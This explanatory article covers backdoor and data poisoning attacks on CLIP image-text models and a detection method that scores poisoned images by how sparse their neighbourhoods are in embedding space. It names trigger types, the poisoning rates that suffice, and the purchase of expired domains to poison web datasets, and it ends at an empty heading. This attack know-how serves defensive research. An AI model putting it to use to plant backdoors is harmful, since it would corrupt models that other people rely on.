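# Why poisoned samples in contrastive image-text pretraining sit in sparse regions of representation space

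## What is contrastive image-text pretraining, and how is it poisoned?

Contrastive language-image pretraining, or CLIP, is a method for training computer vision models on images and the text that accompanies them on the web. A CLIP model turns each image and caption into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the model so that an image's list is more similar to its own caption's list than to those of other captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced the method, using 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. This training is called "pretraining" because it happens once, on a large general collection, before the model is used for a particular task such as sorting photographs or searching them by description.

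Nobody checks 400 million captions by hand, so a person who slips a few image-caption pairs into the collection can teach the model an association of their choosing. Researchers call this data poisoning. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) reported that the trained model places the planted images in unusually sparse regions of its representation space.

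### Two encoders and one space

A CLIP model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder does the same for a caption. These vectors, called embeddings or representations, have the same length (1,024 numbers in one of the models that Huang and colleagues trained, 512 in another), so they are points in one shared space.

Cosine similarity measures how alike two embeddings are. It is computed by scaling both vectors to length 1, multiplying their corresponding entries and adding up the products. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the more similar two vectors are, the closer together they lie.

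### The loss, followed through three pairs

Training proceeds in batches. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of an image with a caption, of which N are the original pairs. The training procedure lowers a single number, the loss, which is small when the original pairs have higher similarities than the other combinations:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j, z^t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j, z^t_k)/\tau)} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_k, z^t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j, z^t_k)/\tau)}$$

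Here $z^x_j$ is the embedding of the j-th image, $z^t_k$ is the embedding of the k-th caption, sim is cosine similarity, and the temperature τ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The first half of the formula measures how well each image's caption can be identified from among all N captions. The second half measures how well each caption's image can be identified from among all N images, which is why the loss is called symmetric.

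Take a batch of three pairs, with invented similarities and τ set to 0.1:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Photo of the bicycle | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Photo of the soup | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

For the dog photo, dividing the row by 0.1 gives 3, 1 and 0.5, whose exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.65, about 24.5 in total. The right caption's share is 20.09/24.5, or 0.82, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that share, 0.20. The bicycle and soup photos give shares of 0.74 and 0.57, and penalties of 0.31 and 0.55. The same calculation down the columns, which matches each caption to its image, gives shares of 0.84, 0.63 and 0.69, and penalties of 0.17, 0.46 and 0.37. The six penalties add up to 2.06, and dividing by 2N = 6 gives a loss of 0.34. A model that gave every combination the same similarity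 would have a loss of log 3, about 1.10.

The soup photo does worst because its similarity to the bicycle caption, 0.15, is close to its similarity to its own caption, 0.20. The effect of this gap depends on the temperature. At τ = 0.01, the same 0.05 gap would give the soup caption a share of 0.99 and almost no penalty. Radford and colleagues let the model learn τ during training, starting from 0.07, and used batches of 32,768 pairs. The poisoning experiments below mostly use batches of 1,024, in which each image is compared with 1,023 wrong captions.

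The contrastive loss treats a caption as correct because it came paired with the image, whether or not it describes what the image shows. An attacker can exploit this by adding images with false captions to the training data.

### Classifying images without labelled examples

A trained CLIP model can classify images without labelled examples of the categories, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each category from a template such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder embeds the captions, and the image encoder embeds the test image. The model predicts the category whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

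The wording affects accuracy somewhat. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues raised accuracy by 1.3 per cent by using the template instead of the bare category name, and by a further 3.5 per cent by averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates. Their best model classified 76.2 per cent of ImageNet correctly without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

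Models in poisoning research are much weaker, because each experiment requires training a new model. Huang and colleagues trained on 2.3 million pairs, with a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, as the image encoder, and reached 16 to 17 per cent on the same benchmark. Their findings about embeddings come from models roughly like this, so applying them to a model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs assumes that its representation space has the same structure.

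### Trigger and caption

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer for any image with a certain alteration, called the trigger, while the model treats other images normally. The chosen answer is called the target. To plant a backdoor in CLIP, the attacker needs a trigger and a caption that names the target.

Suppose the target is "banana", which Huang and colleagues used in their experiments because it is an ImageNet category and common in their training data. The attacker pastes a small chequered square, the trigger, into a photo of a street and replaces the caption with "a photo of a banana", then does the same with photos of a cat, a kitchen and other subjects. Only the square and the banana recur across these pairs. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes what the image encoder learns as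 a shortcut from the trigger to the target's direction in the embedding space, whatever else the picture contains. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target.

In symbols, a triggered image is

$$x' = m \odot \Delta + (1-m) \odot x$$

where x is the original image, Δ is the trigger pattern, ⊙ is multiplication pixel by pixel and m is a mask with values between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere pastes in a patch. A mask of, say, 0.2 everywhere lays a faint picture over the whole photo.

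The triggers in the studies differ a good deal in kind:

- a patch of alternating black and white pixels, 16 by 16, which covers less than 1 per cent of a 224 by 224 image;
- a blended image, here a transparent Hello Kitty over the entire photo;
- a colour filter in the style of Instagram's "Nashville";
- a slight warping of the picture along a grid, from an attack called WaNet;
- a periodic signal, or SIG, which adds a regular wave pattern;
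- a pattern that an image generator produces, from an attack called BLTO.

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) classes patch-style attacks as visible and WaNet as invisible. A patch also puts identical pixels into every image, while a filter or warp changes the whole image in a way that depends on its content. Results for patches may therefore not apply to other triggers.

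In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker replaces an image's caption, as with the street photo above, so that it no longer matches the image. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves the captions alone and adds the trigger only to images whose captions already name the target. For example, the attacker might add the patch to a real banana photo, and a person checking the pairs would find nothing wrong with the text.

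Targeted poisoning aims to make the model misclassify one particular image and no other, without using a trigger. The attacker inserts that image into the training data many times, each time with a different caption about the target class. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, the first study of such attacks on CLIP-type models, explain why the captions should vary. The model can bring a planted pair together by moving either the image's embedding or the caption's, but the attacker needs the image's embedding to move. They argue that when one image has many different captions, it is simpler for the model to move the image. They also vary the captions in backdoor attacks, where each pair has a different photo.

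### How few pairs it takes

The poisoning rate is the fraction of pairs that are poisoned. Carlini and Terzis used Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a public dataset of about 3 million captioned web images. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, or 300 pairs, their patch fooled the zero-shot classifier about half the time, and accuracy on clean images did not drop measurably. In targeted poisoning, only three planted pairs were needed to put the chosen image in the chosen category in 40 per cent of trials.

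Four years after that study first appeared, Huang and colleagues used the same dataset, which dead links had reduced to 2.3 million pairs, so 0.01 per cent was about 230 pairs. Their patch succeeded 100 per cent of the time with the ResNet-50. No one has established what caused the gap between 50 and 100 per cent. The two groups used different optimisers. They also chose captions differently: for backdoors, Carlini and Terzis used only captions already in the training data, while Huang and colleagues describe building captions from templates like those in the zero-shot test. Using such templates should make the attack easier.

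The 0.01 per cent figure applies only to the patch trigger and to targeted poisoning. For the other triggers, Huang and colleagues searched coarsely for the lowest rate that worked well and settled on 0.1 per cent, about 2,300 pairs, or 0.07 per cent for the clean-label attack. They report that supervised learning, in which every image has a label from a fixed list, generally takes 1 to 10 per cent.

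The number of poisoned images may matter more than their share of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis held the number at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, and the attack worked about equally well throughout. With only 75 poisoned images, it weakened once the dataset passed a million pairs. They interpreted this as a threshold number of poisoned images above which adding clean data does not weaken the backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models. Larger image models were also easier to poison. A 1-million-parameter model never learned the backdoor, while a 30-million-parameter model always did.

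### Getting the pairs into a dataset

Most large image-text datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the web domains expire, and anyone who buys one can choose which images later users download from it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that they could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a public list of about 400 million images, for 60 US dollars at 2023 prices. (Huang and colleagues cite this work for a price of 10 dollars.) For 1,000 dollars, they could have controlled at least 0.08 per cent of CC3M, which is eight times the rate that the patch needs.

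The buyer of a domain controls the image but not the caption, which stays fixed in the list. An attacker can still look for addresses whose captions already mention bananas and serve a patched street photo there, which creates the same mismatched pair that a dirty-label attack produces by changing the text.

To see whether poisoning works under this restriction, Carlini and colleagues trained one CLIP model on LAION-400M after swapping 1,000 images in their own copy, 0.00025 per cent of the total. The attack made the model put the targeted image in the wrong category 60 per cent of the time. This was targeted poisoning, not a backdoor, but it shows that size alone doesn't protect a dataset of realistic scale. They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this. They found one suspicious domain in CC3M, which belonged to a reseller serving advertisements, and none in LAION-400M.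 They propose that publishers distribute a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of every image, so that a swapped picture fails the check. However, the check also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized.

Later work has widened the range of attacks. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the images unchanged and poisons the captions, writing them so that the background they describe matches the target category. It reports up to 95.83 per cent success for targeted poisoning, and reports that the attack bypasses RoCLIP, CleanCLIP and SafeCLIP, three defences built for CLIP. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares ten filters and defences and finds that their effectiveness varies widely between attacks, so a defence that works against patches may do little against poisoned text.

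### Why an empty neighbourhood is surprising

Poisoned images would seem likely to sit in a dense region of representation space, because they share a trigger and training gives them a common target. Carlini and Terzis found that after poisoning at 0.01 per cent, pairs of unrelated photos had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the trigger patch, against about 0.1 without it. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) states the common view that a triggered image lands in the embedding neighbourhood of the target class, so it should also be close to clean images of that class.

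Huang and colleagues ran several anomaly detectors on Carlini and Terzis's attack and on others, and found that poisoned images have far sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones. In the review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) write instead that poisoned samples blend seamlessly into the learned representation, so anomaly detectors cannot find them. They write this while describing Carlini and Terzis's attack, but Carlini and Terzis did not run an anomaly detector on it.

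## How do researchers measure whether a neighbourhood is sparse?

The simplest measure of how sparse an embedding's neighbourhood is is its k-dist, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. With k = 16, this is the distance to the sixteenth-closest point. A large k-dist means that a ball around the point must be wide to contain 16 others. Taking the sixteenth neighbour instead of the first prevents a single near-duplicate from making an isolated point look crowded.

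Ranking a whole dataset by k-dist works well only if ordinary points have roughly the same spacing everywhere. Spacing may vary in a photo collection, where thousands of similar beach photos might sit close together while a few hundred pictures of unusual machinery sit far apart. The machinery photos would then have large k-dists without being anomalous.

### Comparing a point with its neighbours

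*LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the problem with a single distance threshold using 502 points in a plane. Four hundred form a loose cluster, 100 form a tight cluster, and two lie outside both. One is far from everything, so a distance threshold finds it. The other lies just outside the tight cluster, at a distance smaller than the normal spacing in the loose one. Any threshold low enough to flag it also flags the 400 points in the loose cluster.

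Their solution, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares the density around a point with the density around each of its neighbours. It starts from a smoothed distance between a point p and a neighbour o, the "reachability distance", which is the larger of their actual distance and o's own k-dist. The density at p, written lrd(p), is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from p to its k nearest neighbours. The score of a point q averages the density ratios over those neighbours, $NN_k(q)$:

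$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(q)}$$

A point as crowded as its neighbours has a local outlier factor of about 1. Breunig and colleagues proved that, for a point deep inside a cluster, this score lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε if the largest reachability distance in the cluster is 1 + ε times the smallest. If the largest distance is at most 10 per cent greater than the smallest, the score stays between 0.91 and 1.10, whether the cluster is loose or tight.

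The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), which Huang and colleagues credit to work by Schubert, Zimek and Kriegel from 2014, drops the reachability distance. In the form that Huang and colleagues use, the density at a point is just 1 divided by its k-dist, so the score becomes

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \frac{\text{k-dist}(q)}{\text{k-dist}(o)}$$

The name "simplified LOF" covers two slightly different formulas. Schubert, Zimek and Kriegel (2014), in *Generalized Outlier Detection with Flexible Kernel Density Estimates*, average the plain distances to all k neighbours. *DCFO* (2025), a paper on explaining outlier scores, describes the version that uses k-dist, the distance to the kth neighbour, as a way to save computing time. Schubert notes in *Class SimplifiedLOF*, a documentation page for the data-mining library ELKI, that results for ordinary points are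 less stable without the reachability distance.

For example, with k = 2, a query point might have two nearest neighbours with k-dists of 0.20 and 0.25. If the query's own k-dist is 0.80, the ratios are 0.80/0.20 = 4 and 0.80/0.25 = 3.2, and SLOF is their average, 3.6. If its k-dist is 0.22, the ratios are 1.1 and 0.88, and SLOF is 0.99.

The query at 0.80 scores high because its two nearest neighbours are far away, while those neighbours have their own nearest neighbours close by. In general, a point far from everything else has its nearest neighbours at the edge of some cluster, so its k-dist is large and theirs are small. This difference disappears if more than k outlying points lie close together, so the score depends on how many poisoned images are among the points compared.

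A score of 3.6 has no fixed meaning across datasets. Schubert and colleagues point out that LOF-type scores offer little control over how large the values become or when a value counts as significant. Exact duplicates are also a problem, because a point with at least k identical copies has a k-dist of zero, and any other point that has it as a neighbour gets an infinite SLOF. Breunig and colleagues assume there are no duplicates, and suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions if duplicates exist.

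### How fast a neighbourhood fills up

Density is the number of points per unit of volume, and how fast volume grows with radius depends on the dimension. Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by 4 and the volume of a ball by 8. So a point whose k-dist is twice its neighbour's has a quarter of the neighbour's density in two dimensions and an eighth in three. SLOF gives a ratio of 2 in both cases.

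The number of coordinates is the wrong dimension to use here. An embedding may have 1,024 of them, but the data near any one point usually vary in far fewer independent directions. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures this effective dimension. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the query. Then

$$\mathrm{LID}_F(r) = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}, \qquad \mathrm{LID}(q) = \lim_{r \to 0^+} \mathrm{LID}_F(r)$$

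For points spread evenly in m dimensions, F(r) is proportional to $r^m$, and the formula gives exactly m. For real data, the result may not be a whole number. The definition requires F to be smooth near the query and takes a limit as the radius approaches zero. This limit cannot be computed exactly from a finite dataset, so researchers estimate LID from the distances to a limited number of neighbours.

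Huang and colleagues use maximum-likelihood estimation, citing a 2004 paper by Levina and Bickel. Suppose that F grows as a power m of the radius, out to the distance $r_k$ of the k-th neighbour. The estimator picks the m that makes the observed distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ most probable:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(q) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

With k = 4 and distances of 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 1.00, the logarithms are −0.105, −0.051, −0.030 and 0. Their average is −0.047, so the estimate is about 21. With distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the logarithms are −2.30, −1.61, −0.69 and 0, their average is −1.15, and the estimate is about 0.9. (Some versions divide by k − 1, because the last logarithm is always zero. They give 16 and 0.65.)

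In the example that gives 21, no points lie within 0.90 of the query, and four lie in the last tenth of the radius. A point far from everything has neighbours like this because the points in a distant group are all about equally far from it. In the example that gives 0.9, the neighbours are spread between near and far, so their number grows slowly with distance.

However, a high LID doesn't prove isolation. Multiplying all the distances by ten doesn't change the estimate, so it doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are. A point in the middle of a dense cloud that varies in 21 directions also has an LID of about 21. Huang and colleagues treat high values as suspicious because earlier studies found them for backdoored images in supervised learning and for adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The estimate is also noisy, with a standard error of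 roughly the true value divided by the square root of k, or about 25 per cent of the true value with 16 neighbours.

### Adding dimension to the density ratio

*Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) introduces the dimensionality-aware outlier score, or DAO. DAO uses LID to turn SLOF's ratio of distances into an estimate of a ratio of densities.

The derivation places two balls of the same radius, k-dist(q), around the query q and around one of its neighbours o. Because the balls have equal volume, the ratio of their densities is the ratio of the shares of the data inside them. The ball around q contains a share of about k/n, where n is the size of the dataset. By definition, a ball of radius k-dist(o) around o contains the same share. So the density ratio compares the data within k-dist(q) of o with the data within k-dist(o) of o. Near o, the share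 grows as the radius to the power LID(o), which makes the ratio approximately (k-dist(q)/k-dist(o)) to that power. Averaging over the neighbours gives

$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \left(\frac{\text{k-dist}(q)}{\text{k-dist}(o)}\right)^{\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(o)}$$

If every LID equals 1, the exponent has no effect and the formula becomes SLOF. Anderberg and colleagues therefore say that SLOF implicitly assumes, without theoretical justification, that the data are one-dimensional around every neighbour.

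In the example with k = 2, suppose that both neighbours have an LID of 3:

| Query's k-dist | Ratios to the neighbours | SLOF | DAO with LID 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 and 3.2 | 3.6 | (64 + 32.8)/2 ≈ 48 |
| 0.22 | 1.1 and 0.88 | 0.99 | (1.33 + 0.68)/2 ≈ 1.0 |

The exponent in DAO greatly widens the range of scores but doesn't necessarily change which points rank highest. If all neighbours had the same k-dist and every LID were the same, DAO would equal SLOF raised to a constant power, and both scores would rank all points identically. DAO is useful when dimension varies across the data. However, DAO also magnifies errors in the LID estimates. A ratio of 1.1 gives 6.7 with an exponent of 20, but 4.2 with 15 and 10.8 with 25.

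Anderberg and colleagues tested DAO on 480 synthetic datasets, each with two clusters in a 32-dimensional space. One cluster had an intrinsic dimension of 8, and the other's ranged from 2 to 32. DAO, SLOF, LOF and k-dist performed equally well when the two dimensions matched. As the dimensions diverged, DAO's performance stayed stable while the others got worse, k-dist most of all. DAO also did better than SLOF on most of 393 real datasets. These comparisons used the best k for each method on each dataset, which a defender couldn't choose without knowing the outliers. DAO won't necessarily beat SLOF on CLIP embeddings, since its advantage depends on how much LID varies there.

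### From training data to a score for each image

Huang and colleagues assume a defender who controls the training but doesn't know the trigger, the target, the poisoning rate or which pairs are poisoned. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a CLIP model in the ordinary way on the untrusted dataset, poisoned pairs included.
2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 image-text pairs from the same dataset.
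3. Compute the embeddings of the batch's images and captions, and pool them as reference points.
4. For each image to be scored, find its 16 nearest neighbours among the reference points, leaving out the image itself.
5. Compute k-dist, SLOF, LID or DAO from those neighbours, and treat higher scores as more suspicious.

The defender can then remove the highest-scoring images and train a new model on the rest. The method requires first training a model on the poisoned data, because the scores depend on where that model places the images, and a model that had not learned the backdoor might place them elsewhere.

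The pseudocode compares every image with a freshly drawn batch. Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, an index entry that reproduces the instructions for the published code, describes comparing each image with the rest of its own batch instead, which takes less computation. The defender can also supply a separate reference set, and the instructions suggest a small clean one when the batch may not reflect a low poisoning rate.

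Batches make the method fast. Comparing each of 2.3 million images with 4,096 reference embeddings takes about 9 billion distance calculations, while comparing each with every image and caption in the dataset would take about 10 trillion. Huang and colleagues report that the method runs in 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, not counting the initial training, which takes about 100 GPU-hours.

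Searching for neighbours only within a batch makes the measure of "local" coarser. A batch of 2,048 contains about one in 1,100 of the images, so an image's sixteenth-nearest image in the batch corresponds very roughly to its 18,000th-nearest in the full dataset. A high score therefore means that the neighbourhood is sparse at this scale, but the image could still have a few dozen near-identical images right beside it.

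### Images and captions as neighbours

Pooling images and captions is complicated in CLIP models because the two kinds of embedding usually aren't thoroughly mixed. Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two separate, narrow regions of the shared space. They attributed this "modality gap" to the initialisation of the neural networks, which makes each encoder map its inputs into a narrow cone before any training, and to contrastive training, which preserves the separation. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, put more weight on the data, attributing the gap to captions containing less information than the images they describe.

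The contrastive loss allows such a gap because it compares images only with captions. At a low temperature, a similarity of 0.30 between a photo and its own caption can produce a low loss if the other captions score much lower.

If an image and its caption have a similarity of 0.30, the distance between them is 1.18. Two unrelated photos with a similarity of 0.50 are 1.00 apart, so each is closer to the other than to its own caption. In a model where these similarities are typical, all 16 nearest neighbours of an image would normally be images, and adding captions to the reference points would hardly change them.

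It is less clear what happens in the small models used for poisoning research. Carlini and Terzis found an average similarity of about 0.1 between unrelated clean photos, which corresponds to a distance of 1.34. A reasonably well-matched caption could be closer to an image than that, but so would the image's nearest 16 photos, which would be much closer than a typical photo. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the neighbours are captions. Their pseudocode includes the captions, but the usage example that Ecosyste.ms reproduces passes only images to the detector.

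The gap alone could also produce high scores. If training pulled triggered images partway towards the target's captions, they would end up in the thinly populated space between the image and caption regions, and their neighbourhoods would be sparse even if nothing else about them were unusual. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require scoring the same images against image-only and caption-only references.

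### A global score for comparison

Isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest of the data. The algorithm picks one coordinate at random, picks a random value between the smallest and largest on that coordinate, and splits the points there. It repeats this within each part until every point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. A point far from the others tends to need fewer cuts to isolate than a point inside a crowd. The score comes from the average number of cuts over many random trees. Huang and colleagues used 100.

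Suppose most points lie between 0 and 0.2 on some coordinate and one lies at 1.0. A single random cut has an 80 per cent chance of falling between 0.2 and 1.0 and isolating that point. The point just outside the tight cluster in Breunig and colleagues' example is hard to isolate this way because it is very close to the cluster relative to the scale of the whole dataset. LOF and SLOF are designed to find such points. If isolation forest and SLOF both flag an image, it is probably far from the data as a whole, not just in a sparser spot than its neighbours.

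Researchers draw the line between local and global methods differently. Huang and colleagues list k-dist as local because it depends only on nearby points. Anderberg and colleagues call it global because it ranks every point on one absolute scale of distance. The disagreement matters because a good result for k-dist alone would show that poisoned images are far from their neighbours, but not that they are in a sparser region than those neighbours.

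### What a two-dimensional plot can show

Huang and colleagues introduce their finding with a t-SNE plot in which poisoned embeddings form a group away from the clean ones. Van der Maaten and Hinton published t-SNE in 2008 as a method for displaying high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Circles on the plot mark the 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned point and of a clean one.

A t-SNE plot is weak evidence about density, because t-SNE evens out differences in density by design. For each point, it converts the distances to other points into probabilities, using a bell curve centred on that point. It sets the width of each curve so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, which makes the curves wider in sparse regions than in dense ones. If a well-separated group were stretched to ten times its size, its curves would also become ten times wider, so the probabilities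 within the group and the resulting plot would hardly change.

Gaps between groups in the plot are also unreliable. The probability for two distant points is close to zero whether they are moderately or extremely far apart, so the method does little to keep the gap to scale. The plot also varies with its settings and random starting positions. Evidence for sparse neighbourhoods therefore has to come from distances in the original space, where the detectors compute their scores.

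### How well a score separates poisoned from clean

The main measure of a detector's performance is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two poisoned images score 5 and 2, and three clean images score 1, 1.5 and 3. The poisoned image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83 per cent. A useless score gives 50 per cent, and a value near zero means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so SLOF values around 4 and DAO values around 50 can give the same AUC.

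The false positive rate at 95 per cent detection, or FPR@95, is the share of clean images wrongly flagged when researchers lower the threshold until 95 per cent of the poisoned images are above it. Huang and colleagues prefer the AUC because, they argue, a defender can't set a threshold to catch exactly 95 per cent of poisoned images without knowing which images are poisoned.

Two attacks with similar AUCs can have very different FPR@95 values. For SLOF with a ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues report AUCs of 99.86 per cent for the patch attack and 97.10 per cent for the clean-label attack. The FPR@95 is 0.25 per cent for the patch attack and 11.23 per cent for the clean-label attack, about 45 times as high.

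In a dataset of 2.3 million pairs with about 230 poisoned ones, a threshold that catches 95 per cent of the poison and wrongly flags 0.25 per cent of the clean images will flag roughly 220 poisoned images and 5,750 clean ones. Fewer than 4 per cent of the flagged images are poisoned. That is good enough for a defender who can do without 6,000 images, but a high score alone is poor evidence that any particular image is poisoned.

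## How strong is the effect, and where does it weaken?

Huang and colleagues tested their finding by planting known poisoned pairs in a dataset, training a CLIP model on it, and checking how highly each detector ranked the planted images. They used two image encoders, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that splits an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and passes information between them through attention layers. They ran the main experiments on CC3M and also tried two larger datasets of roughly 12 million pairs each: CC12M, also drawn from web pages, and RedCaps, drawn from Reddit posts.

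### Results with the ResNet-50

SLOF reached an AUC of 99.86 per cent on CC3M for the patch trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent. On average, a poisoned image scores higher than all but 14 in every 10,000 clean images, so in a dataset of 2.3 million, about 3,200 clean images rank above it.

The other single triggers with replaced captions all gave AUCs above 99.6 per cent. They include colour filters and warps, so the effect doesn't require identical pixels. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the patch needed only a tenth of the others' poisoning rate.

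The AUC depends only on how the scores rank the images, so a value near 100 per cent doesn't show how much emptier the neighbourhoods of poisoned images are. If the scores can be rescaled so that clean and poisoned images follow bell curves of equal width, the patch attack's AUC of 99.86 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 4.2 standard deviations between the two averages, and the clean-label attack's 97.10 per cent to about 2.7. Under the same assumption, a threshold that catches 95 per cent of the poisoned images would wrongly flag about 0.5 per cent of clean images for the patch attack and 15 per cent for the clean-label attack. Huang and colleagues measured 0.25 and 11.23 per cent, so the conversion is crude but gives the right order of magnitude.

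Small differences between these figures could also be due to chance. With only about 230 patched images, the patch result has a standard error of roughly 0.2 percentage points, so a difference between 99.6 and 99.9 per cent means little. The clean-label attack has about 1,600 poisoned images and a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the choice of images does not explain its lower AUC. Retraining the model from a different random start could change the figures further.

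Plain k-dist and isolation forest also detected the poison with high accuracy, though SLOF and DAO generally did better. Because isolation forest scores outliers globally, its success suggests that many poisoned images are outliers relative to the dataset as a whole.

### Why detectors built for backdoors did worse

Huang and colleagues compared the outlier detectors with three existing methods designed to find backdoor samples, each of which relies on a different sign of poisoning. They report that the existing methods fail where the outlier detectors succeed.

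Anti-backdoor learning, which Li and colleagues published in 2021, flags the examples with the lowest loss early in training. The loss on poisoned images usually drops early because the trigger is a simple cue that always goes with the same label, so a classifier learns it faster than it learns what cats and dogs look like.

A low loss is probably a weaker sign of poisoning in CLIP. At a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent, a batch of 1,024 pairs contains a poisoned pair only about once in ten batches, so the model has few early chances to learn the trigger. The loss of a pair also depends on the other captions in its batch, so easy pairs commonly have a low loss whether or not they are poisoned. For example, a clean photo with a distinctive caption can have a very low loss because none of the 1,023 wrong captions resembles the right one.

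Cognitive Distillation, published in 2023 by some of the same researchers as the CLIP study, looks for the smallest part of an image that still produces the same model output. For a backdoored classifier, the trigger alone may be enough, so an unusually small part is suspicious. The method does poorly on CLIP, possibly because CLIP outputs a whole embedding rather than a single label. The patched photos that Carlini and Terzis compared had similar but not identical embeddings, so the rest of the image still affects the embedding, and reproducing it closely may take more of the image than the trigger.

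SafeCLIP, a defence that Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman published in 2024, relies on the mismatch between image and caption. It first trains on images and on text separately. According to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, it then fits a Gaussian mixture, a blend of bell curves, to the similarity scores between images and their captions. It uses this model to put pairs with low similarity in a risky subset and the rest in a safe one.

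SafeCLIP has to measure image-caption similarity after the model can tell a matching caption from a wrong one but before it learns the backdoor. Once the model has learned the backdoor, a street photo with the trigger has a high similarity to its banana caption, because the loss rewards that similarity. Clean-label poisoning is also hard for SafeCLIP to detect, since a banana photo with the trigger matches its banana caption throughout training.

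*When Modalities Fail to Tango* reports a comparison with the same weaknesses. Across nine attacks on CC3M, the average AUC was 58 per cent for anti-backdoor learning and 70 per cent for SafeCLIP's detector. CLIPScore, a simpler use of caption mismatch that measures the similarity between an image and its caption, did far better. Its AUC was above 99 per cent on seven of the nine attacks, but fell to 79 per cent on a clean-label attack and 90 per cent on BadCLIP, which uses an optimised trigger.

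The defender in that comparison has already-trained encoders, which make a mismatched caption easy to notice. Huang and colleagues assume a defender who has only the model trained on the poisoned data, and that model has learned to treat the false captions as correct. Outlier detectors avoid this problem because they use the image's position in representation space and don't depend on a mismatch with its caption.

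### Where the separation shrinks

The results vary more when the model isn't a ResNet-50, the dataset isn't CC3M, or the poisoning doesn't replace captions. The last column below uses each AUC to give the average number of clean images, out of 1,000, that score higher than a poisoned image.

| Attack | Encoder | Dataset | SLOF AUC (%) | Clean images scoring higher, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
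| Patch, caption replaced | ResNet-50 | CC3M | 99.86 | 1 |
| Patch, caption replaced | ResNet-50 | RedCaps | 93.74 | 63 |
| Clean-label | ResNet-50 | CC3M | 97.10 | 29 |
| Clean-label | ResNet-50 | CC12M | 89.73 | 103 |
| Clean-label | ResNet-50 | RedCaps | 89.25 | 108 |
| Blended, caption replaced | ViT-B/16 | CC3M | 88.43 | 116 |
| Clean-label | ViT-B/16 | CC3M | 71.48 | 285 |

SLOF also separated poisoned images less well when Huang and colleagues planted several triggers with several targets at once. That result alone is not enough to explain why, but each trigger may get a smaller share of the poisoned samples in such an attack, and the model may learn each one less thoroughly. If the model simply gave every trigger its own remote region, adding triggers should not matter much.

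### Clean captions

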